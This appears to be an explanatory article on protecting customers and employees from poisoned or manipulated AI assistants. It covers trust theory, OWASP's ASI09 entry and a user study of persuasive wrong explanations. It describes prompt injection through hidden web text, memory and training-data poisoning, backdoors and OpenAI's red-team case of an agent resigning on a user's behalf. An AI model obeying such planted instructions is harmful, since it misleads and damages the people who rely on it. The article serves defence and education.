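# Trust in AI systems as a safety concern: protecting customers and employees against poisoned or manipulated AI

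## What trust in an AI system means and how a system is compromised

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when a wrong or hostile output could hurt them. Companies now provide these systems to customers and employees. Most run on large language models, programs that produce text from patterns in very large collections of writing. An outsider who can alter a system can do harm without stealing data or stopping a service, because people who trust the system act on its altered answers. Security specialists call the alteration a compromise, meaning an unauthorised change to what a system learned, what it remembers, which instructions it receives or what it outputs.

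Suppose a purchasing officer asks her company's assistant to compare three packaging suppliers. The assistant reads the suppliers' websites and returns a table, its reasoning and a recommendation. The prices and delivery times are correct. But one supplier's page contains white text on a white background that instructs any AI system reading it to rank that supplier first and leave out complaints, and the assistant follows the instruction. The answer looks just like the sound one she got last week, and she signs the contract.

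### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research and concerns trust between people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control the party. The definition fits the purchasing officer, who has something to lose and cannot follow how the model arrived at its ranking.

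Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from cooperation, predictability and confidence. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for letting her down. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with bad news. The distinction between trust and confidence comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A person who trusts has seen the risk and accepts it, while a person who has never considered an alternative is merely confident. Many users of an AI assistant are probably just confident that it hasn't been tampered with. They know that it makes mistakes but haven't considered that someone might have manipulated it to serve another party's interests.

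Whether any of this applies to machines is debatable, because the 1995 definition covers a party whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust more broadly, as the attitude that an agent, either a person or an automated system, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See conceded that automation has no intentions and that the mutual awareness between two people who trust each other is missing. But they argued that a machine embodies the intentions of its designers, who build it for a purpose, and that people readily attribute motives to machines with human features such as speech. If that is right, trusting an assistant is partly trusting the people who built it and run it, and an intruder who secretly gains some control over it benefits from trust that users meant for those people.

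Trustworthiness is whether the system and the organisation behind it deserve to be relied on. Trust is a fact about the user, so it can change without any change in trustworthiness, and vice versa.

People rely on an AI system when they act on its output, whether or not they say they trust it. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, including trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour, including reliance. Other factors also affect reliance, so an operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on. Staff whose employer has removed every other tool will rely on an assistant they do not trust, and this still exposes them to attack because an attacker only needs them to act on the output.

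Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's current reliability. Lee and See called trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, which leads people to misuse the system, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which leads people to leave a useful tool unused. They also defined resolution as how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability changes trust only slightly. Specificity is how closely trust follows the capability of individual functions and changes in capability over time. Someone whose trust is highly specific can trust one function of a system while doubting another, and adjusts that trust as capability changes from hour to hour.

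A compromise does its damage on specific questions, so overall accuracy may barely change. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions a month and gets 950 right. An attacker biases its answers to the five questions about packaging suppliers, all of which it would otherwise have answered correctly. Overall accuracy falls from 95 to 94.5 per cent, which no user would notice. A user whose trust exactly matched the assistant's average accuracy would still be misled on all five questions the attacker targeted.

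### What an attacker damages

According to Mayer and colleagues, trust depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and on the truster's general readiness to trust. Ability is skill within a domain, so people may trust an excellent analyst with figures but not with an important client. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a junior employee may hesitate to confess a mistake to a knowledgeable and scrupulously honest mentor because she has no particular attachment to him and might use the information for the company's benefit.

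Lee and See matched these qualities to three kinds of information about a machine. Ability corresponds to performance, which is what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity corresponds to process, which is how the automation works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence corresponds to purpose, which is why the designers built the automation and whether its current use is one they intended.

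The hidden line on the supplier's page barely affects the assistant's ability. The assistant still reads, calculates and writes as well as before, which the attacker needs because a garbled answer would persuade nobody. Its ability suffers only on the targeted question, where its answer is worse than it should be. The assistant loses benevolence first, because its recommendation now serves the supplier. It also loses integrity in the sense of Mayer and colleagues, because it no longer follows a rule that the purchasing officer would accept, such as judging all three firms by the same standard.

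She cannot see this because performance is the only one of the three that she observes directly. Lee and See described how people infer the rest. They infer how a system works from what it does, and what its designers intended from how it works. That is sensible as long as the system serves a single purpose. A compromise adds a second purpose and leaves all the evidence for the first in place. Asking the assistant for its reasons doesn't help much, since the explanation comes from the same altered system as the recommendation. The user therefore keeps trusting a system that has become less trustworthy. A good reputation may even prolong the deception. Lee and See noted that trust is sturdier when it has several foundations, and a user who thinks well of the vendor will probably forgive an odd answer.

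"Integrity" can mean honesty of character, but in security it means that nobody has altered data, instructions or outputs without authority. Either can fail without the other. An operator that secretly sells the top place in its assistant's recommendations is acting dishonestly, even though the system's security is intact. Security has failed when an honest company's assistant obeys text hidden by a stranger, but customers may find it hard to tell this from dishonesty by the company.

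Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the security sense in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They sort attacks on text and image generators by the attacker's goal: making a system unavailable, extracting private information, getting around restrictions on misuse, or violating integrity. An integrity violation makes a system work against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. They write that such violations let attackers "weaponize the trust" of users, because people and businesses rely on these systems for research and office work. They say the changes are often too subtle for users to notice. Operators also have trouble detecting that a model is under attack, which remains an open technical problem.

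### Four places to alter a deployed system

An attacker can tamper with a system's training data, its stored memory, its standing instructions or the content it reads while working. The last three all reach a language model as a single run of text, so the model can't reliably separate its operator's instructions from the contents of a web page. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In prompt injection, the equivalent attack on language models, the model follows instructions placed in the content it reads.

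An attacker can compromise an AI system by planting material in its training data, which is called data poisoning. Developers collect too much text to read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that the most efficient way to train a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) may take 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Much of this text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish on a page that a developer later collects has some influence over the training data. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content. Later stages of training use examples and ratings from many human contributors, any of whom might be hostile.

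Poisoned training text affects a model for as long as the model is in use, and it affects every product that other firms build on that model. Nobody can simply delete the text from the trained model, because training spreads its influence across the parameters. Removing that influence exactly requires retraining, either from scratch or from an earlier saved copy. If an attacker supplied the original model, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen phrase can survive both the buyer's further training and additional safety training. Users see a model that works normally on every subject except the one the attacker chose.

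Many assistants store memories about a user between conversations so that people need not repeat themselves. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a custom rule to always respond formally, and its Microsoft 365 Copilot shows memories as a list of saved facts. Users create these entries by chatting, but an adversary can also add them through prompt injection, according to *Memory*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The adversary doesn't need a password, only a suitably worded sentence in a document or page that the user asks the assistant to read.

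A planted entry affects one user and persists into later conversations until somebody removes it. According to Microsoft, the assistant treats the entry as a legitimate user preference. Users who open the list of saved entries may therefore find one that reads like something they might have requested themselves. If they never open the list, they see only the assistant's consistently biased answers.

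**Standing instructions.** The operator of an assistant normally gives the model a system prompt, a text placed before the user's input that sets the model's role, tone and limits. It often carries more authority than other input. Only the operator's staff and contractors can change it, unless an intruder gains write access to the file or database that holds it. An outsider without that access can still try to override the system prompt by injection, but this does not change the stored text.

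An edit to the stored system prompt requires no training or new software, and it affects every user as soon as the system next loads the prompt. It stays in place until someone notices and restores the original. Customers and employees normally never see the prompt, so they cannot check it for changes. Operators have reasons to keep it hidden, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that companies may regard a carefully worded prompt as a commercial secret.

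**Content read while working.** Assistants look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with it. Other assistants browse the web or read email. Anyone who can put text where the system will look can therefore try to steer it, which makes this the most open of the four routes. The packaging supplier used it. Vassilev and colleagues stress that the attacker here is a third party and that the person using the system is often the victim. The attacker can make the model summarise sources falsely, suppress a source altogether, or recommend a fraudulent product.

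How long the effect lasts depends on where the text ends up. It may spoil only one answer. According to MITRE's *Thread*, malicious instructions in a conversation can keep changing the system's behaviour for the rest of that conversation, which may span several sessions, and can affect more than one person if the service has shared threads. A poisoned file in a company's document store can affect answers again whenever a search retrieves it. The user sees an answer, perhaps with a link to a genuine page where the instruction is invisible to human readers.

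In general, the easier a place is to reach, the sooner the effect wears off, but stored memory is an exception. A web page that an assistant reads once can leave an entry in memory that steers it for months, so the attack is as open to outsiders as one through web content but lasts closer to as long as one through training. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* accordingly groups memory and conversation threads as two forms of one attack. Attackers can also target places other than these four. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, use outside tools such as search or payment functions, and MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers attackers who alter a tool's description, its settings or the results it returns. Someone with direct access to a model's parameters can change them without touching the training data.

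### Compromise and ordinary error

Language models also make mistakes when nobody has tampered with them. They invent references, misread tables and repeat prejudices from their training text. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws such as inaccuracy from their subject because they arise without an adversary. This distinction is useful because a compromise requires an unauthorised change and someone who made it.

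A user can't tell from a single bad answer whether the system was manipulated or made an ordinary mistake. If the assistant had simply misjudged the three suppliers, the purchasing officer would have received the same table and the same recommendation. Ordinary errors tend to occur where a system is weak, such as on obscure subjects or long calculations, and users learn from experience to be careful there. An attacker chooses a target for its value, and that may well be a routine question the system has always answered correctly. Past experience, which users normally rely on to decide how much to trust an answer, then misleads them. Distinguishing manipulation from ordinary error generally requires comparing many answers or inspecting what went into the system, and a user can seldom do either.

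Some cases are borderline. A supplier that fills its website with flattering claims is advertising, and a model that treats them as true has made an ordinary error of judgement. If the page contains a command to rank the supplier first, the supplier is trying to compromise the model. An operator that makes its own assistant favour a paying partner may be deceiving its customers, but this is misconduct rather than a compromise because the operator had the authority to make the change.

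A compromised AI system can harm customers and employees in different ways. A compromised chatbot could send a company's customers to a fake login page under the company's name. Customers usually know nothing about how the chatbot works and can judge it only by the brand. Employees know their tools better, but they use them all day for work in which a mistake can cost the firm money or affect its clients, and they may be blamed for a decision that an outsider influenced.

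Some people are affected by the system without ever using it, such as the two suppliers that lost the packaging contract, or a client who receives a consultant's report without knowing that an AI assistant drafted half of it. The client trusts the consultant, and she cannot adjust that trust to the reliability of a system she doesn't know was used. If the consultant missed the alteration, she is even less likely to catch it.

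## Why organisations treat AI security as a matter of trust

The purchasing officer's company came to harm because she believed a compromised AI system's answer. Security engineers already deal with viruses and stolen passwords and could take on compromised AI too, but the harm also depends on whether people believe its answers. Standards bodies, security groups and AI developers therefore often write about AI security as a question of what people can safely depend on. Microsoft used similar language about ordinary software two decades earlier.

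### From secure software to trustworthy AI

In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. Two worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread through Microsoft's server software the year before. Gates told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with a new feature. He wanted people to be able to depend on computers as they depend on electricity, water and the telephone. His reasons were partly commercial, because customers who could not depend on the software would not adopt whatever else the company built. The Windows division then stopped work on new features for weeks while its developers took security training and searched their code for flaws.

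People who depend on electricity hardly think about it, which is what Luhmann calls confidence. Confidence is a reasonable goal for software whose flaws engineers can find and patch, but a poor one for an AI assistant. Its makers can't promise a correct answer even when nobody has tampered with it, so users need to keep some doubt.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made trustworthiness the organising idea of its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that it published in January 2023. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

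- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

A system is secure if it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability despite attempts at unauthorised access and use, and resilient if it withstands unexpected events or recovers from them. NIST lists data poisoning among the common security concerns and regards a system as only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. An attack on security can also weaken several other characteristics, as when the packaging supplier's hidden text weakened validity and fairness.

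NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI describe systems and the organisations behind them. They don't cover the possibility that an attacker might exploit the user's trust.

### The user's trust as a target

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of serious flaws in web software, includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" as the ninth entry (ASI09) in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks in AI agents. It published the list on 9 December 2025 after working with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), summarises the risk as confident, polished explanations that mislead human operators into approving harmful actions.

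A month later, John Sotiropoulos, one of the three, gave the example of a copilot that checks supplier payments (*Agentic Security*, 2026). A poisoned memory entry influences the check, and the copilot reports that a fraudulent payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". A finance operator reads this and approves the payment. ASI09 is often the last step of an attack that began elsewhere, in this case in the copilot's stored memory.

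The example is hypothetical. Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that the ten risks "are not theoretical", and they named a real incident or a demonstrated exploit for six of them, such as EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. They named none for ASI09. The mechanism is plausible, but their post contains no evidence of how often it has caused harm.

Security researchers also disagree about what the ASI09 entry covers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, applies the code when a person over-relies on deceptive or incorrect output and takes the consequential action, even if the output was an ordinary mistake with no attacker involved. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) instead applies it to agents that trust unverified outside content too much or bypass human confirmation. Companies that use different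 definitions can't compare their totals of ASI09 incidents. The registry covers 451 records within the scope of the OWASP list, and its codes are meant for searching those records, not for estimating how common or severe each risk is.

### Five reasons for the framing

A compromised assistant often causes harm through the people who rely on it. In the payment example, the attacker never touches the payment system, and an authorised operator releases the money. Access controls can't prevent this because they check who is acting, not whether that person has been misled. *The Agent Incident Registry* includes a research demonstration in which people acted on an AI system's output, with more than 30,000 authentic downloads and use in company repositories. The download count shows how widely a false answer can spread, but a demonstration provides little evidence about damage.

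This reason is weaker when an agent acts by itself. In another demonstration in the registry, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. An agent took the action, so nobody had to believe an explanation at that moment. Sotiropoulos's table of priorities lists ASI09 for six of eight kinds of deployment, including office copilots and coding tools, but not for the two in which several agents work together.

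In systems made up of several AI agents, the agents depend on one another's output. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes a developer's trust in an agent, an agent's trust in another agent, and an organisation's trust in the whole system. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which divide programming work among several agents, pass one agent's output to the next with little checking of its meaning. "Trust" between agents is a loose use of the word because they have nothing to lose, but the organisation that deploys them relies on every agent and does have something to lose.

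Technical defences are also incomplete, as both developers and officials have acknowledged. In a post published on 8 December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) disputed the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection, an older database flaw. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a user's text as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark outside content as data or train a model to ignore instructions in it. Both measures lower the risk, but neither guarantees that the model will treat the content only as data.

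David C called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its legitimate powers on their behalf. In his example, a recruitment system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The system then uses the employer's authority to do what the candidate wants. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argued that they can't fully fix this one. He concluded that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, that the people who own the risk have to manage what remains, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

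OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own product two weeks later, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a browser in which an agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack this agent by trial and error. The model proposed a malicious text, received a full record of the agent's response from a simulator, and revised the text, often several times, before settling on a final version.

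In one attack, an email in a user's inbox contained an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it came across the email, treated the instruction as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. It didn't publish how often such attacks succeeded before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the new version was.

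The resignation attack was a test. In its AI incident monitor, the OECD classed the risk to Atlas as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported specific harm (*OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI*, 2025). Outside experts were less reassuring than OpenAI. Nolan reported in *Fortune* that they regarded the risks as "a feature not a bug" (*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025).

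In every system they run, security teams accept some risk that their defences don't remove. With an AI assistant, much of that risk falls on users who can't see it and never agreed to it. The organisation has to decide how much to encourage those users to rely on the assistant, which is a question of trust even if the organisation calls it risk management.

A successful attack on an AI system can also go unnoticed. Security teams normally look for malware, stolen passwords and unusual movements of data, and an altered recommendation may involve none of these. Snyk, which sells security tools, teaches this with an invented case. An employee called Maya comes to trust an AI system called Sentinel more than her own checks, and several thousand customer records leave the network. Investigators find no malware in Sentinel, no stolen credentials and no broken authentication, and they learn that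 a person approved every action.

David C recommends that organisations keep enough records to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything that goes into and comes out of the model. Attackers usually have to refine their methods, so failed attempts to use a tool may reveal them early. Such monitoring works best against attackers who want the system to take an action. An attacker who only wants to change which name appears at the top of a table doesn't need a tool, and the failed attempts will look like ordinary answers. Companies have already tried to influence assistants in this way. Microsoft found hidden instructions that aim to plant favourable entries in assistants' memories. Other attacks are easier to notice, such as one that sends a chief executive an unexpected resignation letter, because the chief executive will probably ring the employee.

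Organisations also have a commercial reason to treat AI security as a matter of trust. A customer who fears that someone else controls an assistant has good reason not to let it read her email. Gates made the commercial argument for trust in 2002, and AI companies have the same interest today. OpenAI wrote that it wants people to trust its agent with their browser as they would trust "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

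The evidence for the commercial argument is thin. Security and AI vendors commission surveys in which customers or executives say that trustworthy AI matters to them, but these vendors have products to sell to worried respondents, and people often buy products they say they distrust. Sotiropoulos's slides include typical survey figures without naming a source. About 70 per cent of senior executives said that innovation takes precedence over security, although 84 per cent called security important, and companies were securing only 24 per cent of their generative AI projects. If the figures are roughly right, weak security has not held back adoption much. The argument also implies that undeserved trust brings in as much money as deserved trust until somebody discovers a compromise, because revenue depends on the trust customers feel.

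The argument from duty doesn't have this weakness. Organisations owe care to the people they invite or require to use a system, whether or not those people would ever find out about a compromise. The duty to employees is especially clear when the employer chose the tool, removed the alternatives and judges staff on work they do with it. Organisations also have duties to people whom the language of trust leaves out. In David C's example, the other candidates for the job may lose an interview because of a sentence in one applicant's CV. They never used the recruitment system, but the employer still owes them fair consideration. How far the law enforces such duties depends on the country and on the organisation's relationship to the person affected.

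Attackers can use people's trust because people rely on AI systems, defences are incomplete and attacks can go unnoticed. Organisations should care because they have a duty to protect their customers and employees. The commercial argument mainly explains why company announcements use the word "trust" so often.

### What changes inside a company

Suppose a retailer's support chatbot has been sending some customers to a fake login page. The security team wants to know how the attacker changed the chatbot and whether they still have access to the company's systems. A trust and safety team, which protects users from abuse and harm, wants to know which customers saw the link and what happened to them. If the company treats the case only as a technical breach, the security team may close it once the chatbot works again, even though customers are still losing money.

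It is harder to decide who should handle an AI failure when nobody knows yet whether there was an attacker. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) counts several kinds of failure as AI incidents, including the EchoLeak exploit and the Air Canada chatbot, which misled a customer with no attacker involved. A separate part of the guide gives diagnostic criteria for each layer of the system to help tell AI incidents from cyber incidents. A company needs someone with authority over both, since the first complaint will often be no more specific than "your chatbot gave me bad advice". Some companies have combined the functions in one post. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* quotes a "Chief Security & Trust Officer" at the exercise equipment maker Peloton, although the job title doesn't show how the work is divided.

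Treating AI security as a matter of trust also affects what a company measures. Managers can assess their filters by counting blocked attacks. To assess how much people rely on the AI, they need to know how often staff act on a planted wrong answer in an exercise, how many people acted on a wrong answer in a real incident, and how long the company took to reach them. Approval rates are especially hard to interpret. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on a widely used kind of AI agent, describes consent fatigue, in which users who get frequent requests stop reading them and click "agree" out of habit. If a log shows that people approved 99.9 per cent of an agent's requests, the agent might be excellent, or people might have stopped reading the requests.

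Companies that suffer a data breach usually tell the people whose data leaked. After an integrity failure, there may be no leaked data, and the people who most need to know are those who acted on altered answers. The company can find them only if it recorded who received which answer. Without that record, it has to warn everyone or no one. Logging inputs and outputs, as David C advises, helps with notification as well as detection, but the company then has to protect a store of private conversations.

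Staff training also changes, teaching employees to check an assistant's recommendations against something it did not produce, as well as to recognise suspicious emails. OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out of sites where they can, give the agent narrow tasks and read its confirmation requests carefully. The first two precautions limit what an attacker can gain, but the third depends on users' attention, which consent fatigue reduces.

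Warnings can even backfire. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people perceive attacks through AI agents, found that security warnings often increased users' trust, apparently because people took them as a sign of openness. The study recommends "calibrated friction", interrupting users at the right moment and making it easy for them to check. Experience also seemed to help. More than 90 per cent of participants deceived by the simulated attacks said they had become more cautious, but they were describing themselves just after being deceived, and their answers don't show that they would catch the next attack.

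### Objections

Many security engineers would rather build systems that need less trust. Willison (2025), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, supports this approach by rejecting the common argument that a defence which works 99 per cent of the time is worth having because no security is perfect. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers use them correctly, and no database would be safe if they worked only 99 per cent of the time.

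Simple arithmetic supports him. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 69 different wordings has an even chance of getting one through:

1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 0.50

With 300 wordings the chance rises to about 95 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failure may do better than this. On this view a company should assume that some attacks will succeed and make sure the attacker gains little from them. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that restrict what it can do, and he likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its powers should drop to those of that party. A company would not let a stranger who emails it make payments from its account, so a model reading strangers' emails should not be able to make them either.

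This argument is strong for agents that act, and companies should probably follow it before they spend anything on awareness campaigns. It is less useful when the product is advice. The purchasing officer's assistant had almost no powers to remove, and the hidden text did its damage by influencing her decision. If she applied the rule strictly, she would give the assistant's summary of a supplier's website no more weight than the supplier's own brochure. That may be wise, but it removes much of the reason for having the assistant. Engineers also tend to protect dangerous actions by asking a person to confirm them, so safety again depends partly on how much that person trusts the system.

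Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, made a different complaint in his essay "AI and Trust" (2023). He separated interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing someone's character, from social trust, which lets strangers deal with one another because laws and other systems make their behaviour predictable. He argued that people already mistake companies for friends, and that AI will make this worse because an assistant speaks like a friend while serving the company that controls it. OpenAI's hope, written two years later, that people will trust its agent like a colleague or friend is a good example of this confusion. Schneier wanted governments to regulate the organisations that build and run AI, with transparency and safety rules backed by meaningful penalties, and to provide publicly run models as an alternative to corporate ones.

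Law can give a company strong reasons to protect its users, but it can't make a model recognise hidden text, and the outsider who planted the text may live outside the jurisdiction of any court involved. Regulators and courts also can't act until somebody notices the alteration. Schneier's proposals and technical security are therefore both necessary, and he would probably agree. As his essay shows, a company that wants customers to depend on its assistant should ask them to trust the company, and should accept obligations that customers can enforce when it fails them.

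Some critics think the whole vocabulary is marketing. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, wrote in 2019 that industry had invented the story of trustworthy AI for its future customers. In his view, only people can be trustworthy. Critics can also point to the security industry, where companies that sell training and products write many of the explanations of ASI09. Cisco, which sells security products, criticised the OWASP lists in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) for covering only ten risks and including little about harmful content, and offered its own framework. The word "trust" is also convenient because "building trust" can mean becoming more reliable or just persuading people to worry less.

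A sceptical customer can tell a real commitment to trust from marketing by looking at what the company gives up, such as when it admits a limit, withholds a risky feature or tells customers that they acted on altered answers. OpenAI's post on Atlas contains some of each. The company publicly admitted that it doesn't expect to solve prompt injection, but it surrounded the admission with optimism and left users to check what the agent was about to do. Treating AI security as a matter of trust is also mostly compatible with Metzinger's point that only people and organisations can be trustworthy, because attackers can still exploit the way people depend on a machine.

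### AI safety and AI security as labels

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, narrowing the name while companies were widening AI security to include people's trust. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, so the new name may have reflected a change in emphasis more than in activity.

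"Security" in the institute's name mostly concerns people who use AI to attack others, while in NIST's list and in a company's security department it mostly concerns people who attack the AI system. "Safety" usually includes accidents and harmful behaviour that no attacker caused, which is why NIST lists safe and secure systems separately among its seven characteristics. A supplier that hides an instruction on its website has attacked an AI system, but the case is far too small for an institute concerned with weapons and organised crime. The company that provides the assistant is left to deal with it, and may still miss it if the safety team looks for harmful content and the security team looks for intruders. Cisco's framework covers security and safety together partly for this reason, but a company can put one person in charge of both without buying a product.

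## Whether people notice manipulated answers

The purchasing officer did not know that someone had steered her assistant's recommendation. Researchers have only begun to test whether other people would notice. Surveys suggest that the public is wary of AI, but in the few experiments so far, wariness did little to help people spot the bad answers.

### What people say about trusting AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG paid part of the cost, but the university team ran the research independently. According to KPMG's web page of the same name (2025), members of representative research panels answered online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The answers are therefore nearly two years old.

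According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 54 per cent of respondents were wary of trusting AI, while 46 per cent were willing to trust it, for example by relying on its output or giving it information. In all 47 countries, people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety and security. Doubting safety more than ability is sensible, but it gives people little protection against manipulated answers. An attacker who changes one recommendation needs the user to believe that the assistant is good at comparing suppliers, and most users believe something like that.

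Trust tended to be higher where people knew more about AI, had benefited from it and thought the safeguards adequate. Melbourne Business School reports that people with greater AI literacy trusted AI more and also used it more critically. About half of all respondents felt that they didn't understand AI, and only two in five had any AI training. Nearly three in four had experienced benefits such as greater efficiency. People in emerging economies reported more knowledge and more benefits than people in advanced economies, and were more likely to find existing regulation and safeguards sufficient. They also trusted AI more (57 per cent compared with 39 per cent). Overall, only 43 per cent considered current laws sufficient, and 70 per cent wanted regulation.

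These are correlations, and the causation may run in either direction, since people who already trust AI use it more and so learn more about it. The law, a user's training and past good experiences wouldn't help anyone notice a compromise, because none of them changes when someone hides an instruction on a web page.

Employees also rely on AI more than these levels of trust would suggest. The survey's work section covered more than 32,000 people, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, and 58 per cent of them intentionally used AI at work. Gillespie and colleagues found that two in three employees relied on AI output without evaluating it, and that more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI. These figures count employees, so they don't measure how many answers go unchecked. Half said they used AI instead of working with colleagues or supervisors, and more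 than half avoided revealing that they had used it. A colleague who might have spotted a strange recommendation may therefore never see it, or may not know that it came from AI.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested whether people would recognise a bad answer, which a survey can't show. It assumes an attacker who can't change the question or the AI's answer but controls how the system explains that answer. Such an attacker might inject instructions into the explanation template, retrain the model on misleading examples, or rewrite the text on its way to the screen. The study measured a weakness that OWASP's ASI09 entry only describes.

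Researchers took multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a common test of language models, on subjects from medicine to law. For each question, they gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and told it to assume the answer was correct and defend it in a few sentences in an assigned style. Smaller models checked the style and estimated how much an ordinary reader would trust each explanation. The researchers then discarded the least convincing explanations, as a real attacker probably would.

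The 205 participants came from a US university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each saw 40 questions in random order, along with the AI's answers and explanations. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. For each question, participants rated their trust from 1 (none) to 7 (complete) and gave a reason for the rating: the explanation itself, their own confidence about the answer, their attitude to AI, or something else.

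Fan and colleagues call their main measure the trust miscalibration gap:

ΔT(q, s) = E_u[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E_u[T(u, q, e_B(q))]

Here T is the trust rating that user u gives on question q, and E_u is the average over users. The attacker's explanation, e_A, supports a wrong answer in style s, and the benign explanation, e_B, supports the correct one. The gap is average trust in wrong answers minus average trust in correct ones. If people could tell the answers apart, the gap would be well below zero. A gap of zero means they trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answers more.

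| Trials | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Participant relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Participant relied on attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
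| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

Participants named the explanation as the reason for their trust rating in about 65 per cent of trials, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those trials they trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones. They relied on their own knowledge in about a fifth of trials with wrong answers and a quarter of trials with correct ones. In those trials they rated their trust in correct answers well over a point higher than in wrong ones.

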